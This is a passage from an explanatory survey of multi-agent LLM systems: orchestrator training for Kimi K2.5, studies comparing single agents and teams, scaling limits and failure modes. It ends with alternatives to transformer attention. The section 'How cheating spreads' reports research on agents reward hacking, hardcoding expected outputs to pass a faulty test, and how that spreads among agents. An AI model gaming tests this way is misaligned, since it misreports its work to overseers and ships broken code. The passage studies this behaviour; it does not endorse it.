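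The orchestrator then becomes the bottleneck. If 300 sub-agents each return 1,000 tokens, it has to read 300,000 tokens, which is more than the 262,144-token context Moonshot used to test Kimi K2.6. In large teams, sub-agents have to keep their reports very short or return them in batches.

Work that has to happen in sequence sets another limit. Let s be the share of a task that only one agent can do at a time, such as getting the list of companies and writing the final answer. If n agents divide the rest evenly, the speedup is at most

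1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers originally applied to computers with several processors. With s = 0.3 and n = 10, the result is 1 / (0.3 + 0.07), or about 2.7. With a hundred agents it rises only to about 3.3, and no number of agents could push it past 1 / 0.3, or about 3.33. The formula leaves out the time agents spend exchanging messages and waiting, so real teams do worse.

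### From written workflows to trained orchestrators

In early LLM teams, a developer fixed the roles and the order of work in advance. One agent might write a specification, another the code and a third the tests. Gao and colleagues consider such teams easy to control and analyze but hard to extend to other tasks. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* traces the company's approach to an employee who was automating the daily collection of stock information. After writing a hundred lines of if-else rules, she realized she was building a multi-agent system by hand.

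A developer can instead let the model organize the team and guide it with a prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The instructions in *MS-Eval* (2026) offer three types of sub-agent: planners, explorers that only read, and coders that can change files. In the examples included, three coders, each responsible for one document, write three independent monthly summaries at the same time, while an explorer handles a read-only comparison. Gao and colleagues also extracted lessons from earlier runs and added them to the orchestrator's prompt, which improved results on several tasks.

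Training changes how multi-agent systems work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides orchestration into five decisions that a model could learn: when to start a sub-agent, which agent to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. Zhang found no reinforcement learning method aimed explicitly at the decision to stop among the 84 works surveyed.

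### How Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, contains the most detailed public account of a trained orchestrator. The model is a transformer with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active for each token. Moonshot calls its training method parallel-agent reinforcement learning.

During this training, Moonshot changed only the orchestrator's parameters. The sub-agents were frozen, which means they ran on fixed earlier versions of the model. The final answer is not a reliable measure of each sub-agent's work, so training the whole team on it would have reinforced some bad work and discouraged some good work. With the sub-agents frozen, the orchestrator receives their reports as it would the results of any other tool. Moonshot began with small sub-agents to save computation and later switched to larger ones.

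The reward for each attempt has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The term r_perf measures the quality of the final result. Used alone, it often leads to what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself although it could start sub-agents. The term r_parallel therefore rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents. But the orchestrator could collect this reward by starting dozens of sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the term r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training only r_perf counted.

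Moonshot also limited how long an attempt could take, measured in critical steps:

Critical steps = Σₜ ( S_main,ₜ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ )

The sum runs over the stages t of an attempt. S_main,ₜ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, usually one, and S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ is the number taken by sub-agent i. Because the sub-agents in a stage run in parallel, only the one that takes the most steps counts.

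Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps, and one more step to write the answer. The team takes 54 steps in total but only 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 critical steps. Dividing the 30-step job equally between two sub-agents reduces the critical steps to 17. Dividing the 10-step job instead would leave them at 32.

Moonshot trained the model on tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within the limit, such as searching many independent sources or downloading a large number of files. The tasks did not include instructions to work in parallel, but as training progressed, both accuracy and the average number of sub-agents running at once increased.

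### What the training achieved

Moonshot compared K2.5 working alone with K2.5 as the head of a team, which it calls Agent Swarm.

| Test | One agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, difficult research questions on the web | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch, collecting many facts from many sources | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test of large parallel tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

Most of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp can be achieved with a much simpler method than a swarm. A single K2.5 agent scored 74.9% when it discarded its accumulated history each time its context filled up. The gap between a single agent using this method and a swarm is similar for the newer K2.6, which scored 83.2% alone and 86.3% as a swarm, according to Moonshot's launch page.

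The time savings are larger. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given accuracy 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its advantage grew as the target accuracy rose. By Amdahl's law, a 4.5-fold speedup is possible only if at most 22% of the work is sequential, so collecting facts from many sources suits this method unusually well. The swarm saves time but not necessarily computation, since critical steps count only the slowest branch. Moonshot warns customers that swarm tasks use significantly more credits than ordinary agent tasks.

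Gao and colleagues tested K2.5 outside Moonshot's own software, along with nine other models. Every orchestrator used the same harness, chose from the same sub-agents and had to delegate all the work. K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer. K2.5's average score over eight types of task was 32.8, ninth among the ten models, while GPT-5.4 led with 50.5. However, K2.5 came second to GPT-5.4 on two tests of delegation, a treasure hunt and a search for the causes of system failures. Moonshot's training may have made K2.5 better at starting sub-agents than at using them, at least in an unfamiliar harness.

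### Products from the leading laboratories

Anthropic's 2025 research system was small by comparison, with Claude Opus 4 leading three to five sub-agents that ran on the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's internal research test, the team outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Compared with a chat, an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, according to Anthropic figures relayed by Simon Willison. Token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance in Anthropic's analysis, so much of the team's advantage may have come from using more computation.

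Moonshot has increased the size of its teams much further. The launch page for Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps, and K2.6 raised the limits to 300 and 4,000 in April. At those limits, each sub-agent averages 15 steps in K2.5 and about 13 in K2.6, so the individual jobs are short. In one of Moonshot's examples, K2.6 started 100 sub-agents to match a user's CV with 100 jobs in California and produced a tailored resume for each job. If a sub-agent fails or stalls, K2.6 can give its task to another. Agent Swarm now runs on Kimi K3, which came out in July, and the limit is still 300 sub-agents.

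OpenAI and Anthropic also sell products that run agents in parallel. OpenAI presents its Codex app as a command center for software agents, while Claude Code has built-in sub-agents and lets users define their own. But Zhang found in May 2026 that neither company had disclosed whether it trains its models to coordinate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the agents' coordination comes from training and how much from prompts and the harness.

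Moonshot's method changes the model as well as the system around it, because it trains the orchestrator to produce a new kind of output, the calls that start and direct sub-agents. The orchestrator is still a transformer that predicts tokens. In Claw Groups, a preview feature of K2.6, it can assign work to people and to agents that have their own tools and memory and run on any model, including those from other companies.

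## When do several agents do better than one?

A team of agents does better than one mainly when the task divides into parts they can work on separately, or when there is more material than one agent can handle well. Teams usually do worse when each step depends on the last. Many reported gains come partly from the team's extra computation, and they shrink or vanish when researchers give a single agent the same amount of computation.

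### The same tasks with one agent and with teams

Kim and colleagues tested a single agent and four kinds of team (independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid) on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran nine models on four benchmarks and eight on the other two, because Anthropic had retired one by then. Testing each model in all five arrangements gave 260 configurations. They kept the tools and prompts the same and gave the single agent more rounds of reasoning to make up for a team's parallel work.

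The table gives the average success rate of one agent and the relative change with the best and worst kind of team.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent, financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralized | +57%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus, research on the web | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralized | −35%, independent |
| Workbench, office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralized | −11%, independent |
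| Terminal-Bench, command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralized |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| PlanCraft, crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

A centralized team raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, while an independent team cut the rate in Minecraft from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

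The records of individual runs help explain the extremes. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stones into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. In financial analysis, a single agent went through news and company filings one after another and covered few of them in depth. The team examined news, filings and business operations in parallel, and the orchestrator combined the findings. Kim and colleagues rate the two benchmarks as almost equally complex (0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the difference in results seems to depend on whether the task can be divided.

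The token budgets may not have been equal. The study reports an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every arrangement, but also three times as many successes per token for one agent as for a centralized team, although both completed 46% to 47% of tasks. The teams probably used some tokens that the budget did not count. This strengthens the evidence that teams did worse on some tasks, but weakens the evidence for their gains on others, which the extra tokens might partly explain. The study's overhead figures, from 58% for independent teams to 515% for hybrid ones, exactly match the increase in turns, so they probably measure extra turns rather than extra tokens.

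### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate from properties such as the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. One part of it describes how the effect of adding agents depends on how well a single agent does:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 · z

Here z is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at z = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, the formula predicts that more agents make the result worse. One reason is that a strong single agent leaves few failures for a team to fix, while the coordination overhead remains.

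The threshold is less exact than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the zero point anywhere from z = −0.31 to z = 0.66. Chance may also produce part of the pattern, because a lucky single-agent score makes every team look worse by comparison. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases, but each score there rests on only 20 tasks, and the regression had used the same data. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

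### How a weak formula can pick the right team

The regression predicts success rates rather poorly. Its R² compares its squared errors with those of a forecaster who always predicts the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

For each configuration i, yᵢ is the actual success rate, ŷᵢ is the predicted rate, and ȳ is the average of all the actual rates. A perfect formula has an R² of 1. Kim and colleagues got 0.373 using cross-validation, predicting each configuration's success rate with a formula fitted to other configurations. The formula removes only about 37% of the squared error compared with always predicting ȳ. Yet it picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a formula based on the model's ability alone.

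Both figures can be correct because choosing an arrangement only requires ranking the options correctly. Suppose a centralized team succeeds 60% of the time, a single agent 50% and an independent team 40%, and the formula predicts 40%, 30% and 20%. Every prediction is 20 points too low, which lowers R², but the formula still picks the centralized team.

The 87% applies to benchmarks that the formula was fitted to. When Kim and colleagues left a whole benchmark out of the fitting, the formula predicted its success rates poorly. Detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated added little, since a simpler formula with only the model's ability, the tools and the number of agents had an R² of 0.360. A developer with a new kind of task would still have to test both options.

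### One agent with the team's budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more directly. They gave one agent the same limit as a whole team, counting only thinking tokens, which a model uses for intermediate reasoning. The questions, such as where the founder of a certain company was born, required linking several facts.

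Their theoretical argument uses a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything available to a single agent, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarizes. But it describes an ideal reader, and real models overlook things in long or confusing texts. It also applies only when the team starts from the same material as the single agent. Agents that search separately can find documents a single agent would never have opened.

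The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions. In the sequential team, each agent solves one step and passes on its result. In the debate, two agents answer the question and criticize each other's answers. In the ensemble, a judge picks the best of several independent answers.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
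| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a large token budget, debate and the ensemble almost caught up with the single agent but did not, on average, overtake it. Some individual models were exceptions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on the harder set of questions, while a single agent scored 41.9%, or 45.5% when Tran and Kiela told it to analyze the question before answering.

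When 30% of the tokens in the material were replaced with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics hurt both, and the single agent kept its lead. Teams may therefore help when the context is badly corrupted, but a few distractions don't justify using one.

Results from Gao and colleagues suggest that very long material can have a similar effect. On questions about sets of documents averaging over 200,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 16.1 alone and 40.4 when it orchestrated a team of sub-agents. On a file-downloading task, it scored higher alone (40.1 against 34.3). This comparison is weaker than Tran and Kiela's because the orchestrator could choose sub-agents that ran on other models and the budgets were not equal.

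One agent and a team also tend to differ in which questions they get right. Tran and Kiela gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,175 questions, of which 124 were answered correctly only by the single agent, 72 only by the sequential team, and 265 by both. A perfect judge choosing between the two answers would have been right 39% of the time, compared with 33% for the single agent. But running both takes about twice as much computation, and the judge would have to be far better than the ones in these experiments.

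### Replacing a team with skills

Some teams consist of one model playing several roles, so a developer can give all the roles to a single agent instead. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, converts each agent into a skill, a named set of instructions that the model can choose to follow. If a team has one agent to break down a math problem, one to solve it and one to check the result, the single agent that replaces them does all three in one call.

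With GPT-4o-mini, the conversion reduced token use by 54% and waiting time by half, on average. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on school mathematics and rose from 84% to 88% on questions that combine several facts. Both versions scored 100% on a programming test, but it only checked whether the code had valid syntax.

Li notes that the conversion preserves a team's behavior only if the agents can work in sequence, share the whole history and run on the same model. It does not work for debates between opponents, for independent attempts at the same problem, or for agents with private information. Li also tested collections of 5 to 200 skills and found that the model chose accurately up to a certain number of skills and much less accurately beyond it, especially when the skills resembled one another. Sorting the skills into categories helped, because the model could choose a category first.

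### How many agents are enough?

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Their fitted curve is

turns = 2.72 · (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. If the total budget stays at 4,800 tokens, ten agents have only about 30 tokens for each turn, while a single agent, which takes 7.2 turns on average, has almost 670. Kim and colleagues conclude that under a fixed budget, agents have too little room to reason once a team grows beyond three or four.

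In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the size of a simple discussion group from one agent to eight. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then wrote the answer. With models of 70 or 72 billion parameters, accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the group grew. Groups of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gained nothing from discussion.

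Larger groups also produce longer conversations, which could explain the decline. To test this, the team added neutral filler so that every group's conversation was the same length. Accuracy still rose and then fell as groups grew. In abstract algebra, for example, it was 60.8% with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. Redundant and conflicting contributions are therefore a more likely cause than length. The evidence is thin, though, because each of these figures comes from 17 questions asked three times, and the difference between four agents and eight is 37 correct answers against 33.

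Performance can peak at a much larger team size if agents share information differently. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, present ScaleMAS, in which agents write short results to a shared store instead of sending each other messages. They search the store and open individual entries. Each search returns only a limited number of entries, so an agent in a team of 128 does not have to read more than an agent in a team of four.

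The search favors entries that other agents have built on. Each entry starts with a weight s of zero, and every time a new entry cites it, the weight changes to

s + α(1 − s)

If α is 0.2, the first citation raises the weight to 0.2 and the second to 0.36. Weights also decay over time, so entries that agents stop citing sink in the results. With eight agents on BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy was 60.0% with this ranking and 40.8% when the search considered only matching words.

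The benefit of a larger team still depended on the task. Qi and colleagues ran these tests with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model:

- On Contradiction Audit, where agents look for conflicting statements in software manuals, the score rose with every doubling of the team, from 4.1% with one agent to 29.4% with 16 and 50.9% with 128.
- On FATE-M, a set of theorems to prove in Lean, it rose from 24.0% with one agent to 56.0% with 16 and then leveled off just below 60%.
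- On SWE-bench Verified, it leveled off after eight agents.

Contradiction Audit suits large teams unusually well. Qi and colleagues designed it to reward combining information from many agents, and it doesn't penalize false reports, so a team can gain by reporting more pairs. These features can't fully explain why large teams do well, since two other team designs never exceeded 7% at any size.

To separate the effect of communication from that of extra attempts, Qi and colleagues had four agents keep notes in the store but read only their own. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 55.1% to 46.8%, and it was 38.0% without any store. So about half of the 17-point advantage over independent agents came from reading other agents' notes, and the rest came from each agent's own notes. ScaleMAS also beat other teams that used similar amounts of computation, but the study did not test one agent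 with as much computation as a whole team.

### How teams fail

In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues catalogued 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail and grouped them into faulty specifications, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. Kim and colleagues started from these groups and measured more specific errors. Single agents overlooked a fact established earlier at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%. The rate for centralized teams was 8.3%, because the orchestrator brought the findings together. But agents in teams also misread messages or got in each other's way. The rate of these coordination failures was 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones, which have the most complicated rules for who talks to whom.

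Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the record of each run, and not counts of wrong answers. Independent teams failed at 63.0% of tasks and single agents at 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. For centralized teams, the ratio is almost exactly 1. Independent teams still have a weakness, since no agent compares their results and one agent's mistake goes straight into the final answer.

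Two programmers often divide a job, but AI agents have done this poorly. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that the best coding agents "lose nearly half their capability when paired up to share work". Yang attributes the loss to weak coordination rather than weak coding.

### How cheating spreads

Sharing work also lets agents copy bad behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Suppose a function should return 6 for a certain input but the test expects 7. An honest agent submits the correct code or reports the faulty test, while a cheating agent breaks the instructions by adding a line that returns 7 for that input alone.

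When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In a team with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the rise from 7% to 94% comes from the instructions. The teams were told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. This sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. Vaid also ran a cleaner comparison, varying only the number of accepted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

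An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. These agents could see from the record that the cheat was wrong, but they could also see working code. Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet judged the earlier cheat, compared with 82% if it had already accepted it.

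In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbors, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Three rounds later, 30% of the agents were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. The results also suggest that cheats could spread in systems like ScaleMAS. If agents reuse a cheat, a search that favors often-cited entries could show it to more agents. Qi and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

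### What would one agent have done?

Teams of agents have also produced important results. In December 2026, a team of Google DeepMind's agents proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of number systems. Searching for a proof suits a team because agents can pursue different ideas in parallel and a computer can check the finished argument. But the proof alone doesn't establish that a team was necessary. To find out, researchers would have to give a single agent the same problem, model, human guidance and computing budget.

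The closest available comparison is an engineering case study by Virk and colleagues on faster text generation. The orchestrated team reached 4.58 times the original speed, while a single long-running agent reached only 1.80 times in about the same number of hours. The single agent tended to settle on one approach, which could also hold it back in mathematics. However, each figure comes from a single run, and a team working in parallel can use many more tokens in the same time. A fairer comparison would be between the team and a set of independent agents with the same total token budget, each starting from a different idea.

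### Do better models make teams unnecessary?

The 45% threshold suggests that teams add less as models improve, at least on any given benchmark, because a single agent passes the threshold on more tasks. Tran and Kiela also compared several versions of Gemini without a limit on thinking tokens. Newer versions improved both the single agent and the sequential team, but the team never gained a consistent advantage.

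Other results go against the claim. In financial analysis, a single agent using OpenAI's models succeeded 46.5% of the time, just above the threshold, and a centralized team raised this to 79%. In Moonshot's figures for BrowseComp, a team of Kimi agents had a small lead over a single agent that managed its context well, and that lead barely shrank between K2.5 and the stronger K2.6.

Working together can also help more when the agents use a stronger model. In experiments by Li and colleagues, discussion sometimes helped larger models but did not help small ones. Qi and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model than Qwen3.5-9B, on a harder version of Contradiction Audit. Eight agents using ScaleMAS scored 57.5%, compared with 10.6% for one agent.

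Better models make teams unnecessary for tasks that one agent can already do well, but people then move on to harder and larger tasks. A team can also be worth using when it is no more accurate than one agent, because it may finish sooner. The equal-budget studies provide little evidence about the largest jobs, because they used far fewer tokens. Kim and colleagues allowed about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, and Tran and Kiela allowed at most 10,000 thinking tokens in their main comparison. ScaleMAS teams used millions of tokens on a single problem.

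## What could replace the transformer inside the model?

Some leading open language models have replaced most of their attention layers with layers that need less computation. They keep some attention layers because the replacements lose exact details from long texts. Other developers keep attention in every layer but skip most of the text when computing it. Two other proposals change how a model arrives at its answer. Text diffusion fills in many words at once, and latent reasoning replaces written intermediate steps with repeated internal computation.

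### What attention costs

Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Transformers?*, give the full formula for attention as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) · V

As before, Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. The number dₖ is the length of each key, and dividing by its square root keeps the match scores from growing with that length.

The model compares each token in a text with itself and every earlier token, so a text of n tokens requires n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. That is about 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, or 10,000 times as many comparisons for a text 100 times as long.

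Outside attention, the network does the same amount of computation for every token, however long the text. For a network that represents each token by d numbers, Fichtl and colleagues estimate the total computation for n tokens at roughly n²d + nd². The second term is larger in short texts, so replacing attention saves little computation there.

Long texts also take up memory, because the software caches each token's keys and values to avoid computing them again for every new token. A model might have 60 layers and store eight keys and eight values per token in each layer, with 128 two-byte numbers in each key or value. Its cache would need about 246 kilobytes per token, or 246 gigabytes for a million tokens.

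Developers have substantially reduced the memory and time that attention requires. A layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and in the original design each head has its own keys and values. In *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, Raschka explains two ways to store less of this data. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values. Multi-head latent attention, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stores a compressed version and reconstructs the rest when needed. In DeepSeek's own tests, sharing made the model somewhat worse, while compression preserved its performance much better. Another technique, FlashAttention, moves less data in and out of the chip's slower memory and runs two to four times as fast, but it still makes every comparison between tokens.

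### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention removes the softmax. In its simplest form, the output for token t is the sum of all values so far, each multiplied by the match between its key and the current query. Without the softmax, the model can add up the keys and values first and apply the query afterward:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

Here qₜ, kₜ and vₜ are the query, key and value of token t, oₜ is the output, and S is a table of numbers that serves as the memory. If keys and values have 128 entries each, S has 16,384 entries, whether the model has processed ten tokens or ten million. Each new token takes the same amount of computation, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the text.

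State-space models, which come from control theory, have a similar update:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

The memory is h, the input is x and the output is y. A determines how much of the old memory survives, B determines what the layer writes to memory, and C determines what it reads out. An early version, S4, applied the same A, B and C to every token. Mamba, from 2023, computes all three from the input, so it can store a name and let filler words fade.

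Such a memory can lose the exact values it stores. Suppose a text gives access codes for three people, and each person has a key of two numbers. Anna's key is (1, 0) and her code is 7, Ben's is (0, 1) with code 3, and Cleo's is (0.6, 0.8) with code 5. Simple linear attention adds up 7·(1, 0) + 3·(0, 1) + 5·(0.6, 0.8) and stores (10, 7). A query for Anna's code then returns 10 instead of 7.

Newer layers reduce this interference. Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba's Qwen models use, looks up what the memory already holds for a key and corrects it:

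Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The gate αₜ sets how much of the old memory to keep, βₜ sets the strength of the correction, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves S unchanged. The table below uses α = β = 1. For attention, it uses match scores multiplied by 20, so that the best match gets nearly all the weight.

| Person | True code | Simple linear attention | Gated DeltaNet's rule | Attention |
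|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7 | 10.00 | 6.04 | 7.00 |
| Ben | 3 | 7.00 | 1.72 | 3.04 |
| Cleo | 5 | 11.60 | 5.00 | 4.96 |

The corrected memory gets the latest code right but damages the two older ones. Keys interfere unless they are at right angles to each other, and at most 128 keys with 128 entries each can meet that condition.

A better update rule could not remove the limit entirely. At 16 bits per entry, a table of 16,384 entries holds about 262,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens carries 18 bits, so the table can hold at most about 14,500 random tokens exactly. The practical limit is much higher, because a real model has many such tables and ordinary text is far more predictable than random tokens. But the limit is still fixed, because the tables, unlike an attention cache, do not grow with the length of the text.

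Published comparisons support this. Fichtl and colleagues report that HGRN2, a model with an enlarged fixed memory, beat Mamba on a benchmark of long sequences. Pretrained transformers such as LLaMA still did better on long-context tasks. They also list weaker recall among the limitations of RWKV, another family of fixed-memory models.

### Mixing the two

A hybrid model uses fixed-memory layers for most of its processing and keeps some attention layers for looking up exact details. Most hybrids alternate the two types of layer, while a few run both side by side and combine their outputs. Qwen3-Next, from 2025, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Raschka considers it the first prominent hybrid close to flagship level. Its developers then used the same pattern for their main series, Qwen3.5.

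If the 60-layer model from the earlier example kept attention in only 15 layers, its cache for a million tokens would shrink from 246 to about 61 gigabytes, and the number of comparisons would fall by three quarters. That number would still grow with the square of the text's length, because the remaining attention layers compare every pair of tokens.

It is harder to establish whether hybrids match full attention in quality, because finished models also differ in data and size. Jamba, a mix of Mamba and attention layers, performed about as well as Llama 2 70B and Mixtral and processed three times as much text per second, but this does not show what the Mamba layers contributed. In 2025, Moonshot made a more direct comparison between Kimi Linear, a hybrid that also has a three-to-one pattern, and a full-attention model trained with the same recipe. Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear scored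 higher, needed up to 75% less cache, and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

The Chinese company MiniMax, by contrast, returned to standard attention after trying linear attention. Its MiniMax-01 models used full attention only in every eighth layer and a form of linear attention in the rest. According to Fichtl and colleagues, MiniMax found that models with linear attention predicted text better than models with standard attention for the same amount of computation. Yet the later MiniMax M2.5 uses ordinary grouped-query attention throughout. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* relays the company's explanation that linear attention had worked well on ordinary prompts but was less accurate in reasoning and in longer conversations. A model can have a low average prediction error despite such a weakness, because it can guess most words without recalling any exact detail.

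Moonshot and MiniMax used different linear layers, ratios and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The results suggest that developers should test a hybrid on long reasoning and agent tasks before relying on it.

### Attention that skips most of the text

Developers can also keep attention but have each token attend to fewer others. In sliding-window attention, a token draws only on a fixed number of recent tokens. With a window of 1,024, a million-token text requires about a billion comparisons per head instead of 500 billion. A few layers keep full attention to carry information across longer distances.

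Google's Gemma 2 alternated windowed and full layers, with a window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 has five windowed layers for each full one and a window of 1,024 tokens. In Google's tests, these changes made the model only slightly worse. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has a window of 128 tokens.

A fixed window misses important text that lies too far back. DeepSeek Sparse Attention instead learns which earlier tokens matter. A small component called the indexer quickly scores every earlier token for relevance, and a selector passes only the highest-scoring ones to the main attention computation. If the selector keeps 2,000 tokens, the main computation for the millionth token averages 2,000 values instead of a million.

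This design saves computation but little memory, since any earlier token might be selected later and has to stay in the cache. DeepSeek therefore combines it with compressed keys and values. The indexer still scores every pair of tokens, so its computation remains quadratic in the length of the text, although each comparison takes much less computation. But the model can still retrieve an exact detail that it hasn't attended to for half a million tokens, whereas a fixed-size memory may have overwritten it.

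Raschka's guide, written before DeepSeek released V4, covers the main open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They fall into four groups.

| Design | Examples |
|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer, with shared or compressed keys and values | MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2, Mistral Large 3 |
| Attention to selected earlier tokens | DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 |
| Mostly sliding windows, with some full attention | Gemma 3, MiMo-V2-Flash |
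| Mostly fixed-size memory, with some full attention | Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Ling 2.5 |

Every model in the table still uses attention. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly do not disclose the architectures of their leading closed models, and some of these could already be hybrids. This secrecy also complicates a public bet on whether transformers will still lead in 2027.

### Can a faster layer do everything attention does?

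Theorists have shown that, if a certain conjecture is true, attention can do some tasks that no substantially faster method can. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) study how to find the most similar or least similar pair among n documents. They represent each document as a list of zeros and ones that records which keywords it contains, so the inner product of two lists is the number of keywords the documents share.

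The Orthogonal Vectors problem is to decide whether any two of n lists have an inner product of zero. Checking every pair takes about n² steps, and the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture is that no algorithm does substantially better. Under this conjecture, for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm can solve the problem for n lists of length c·log n in time n^(2−ε).

A model that could always find the least similar pair in time n^1.9 would also solve the Orthogonal Vectors problem, because the least similar pair has no keywords in common exactly when some pair has none. If the conjecture is true, no such model exists, and the same holds for any design that runs in time n^(2−ε), regardless of training. Finding an approximate answer within any fixed factor is just as hard, because when the lowest similarity is zero, the approximation must also be zero.

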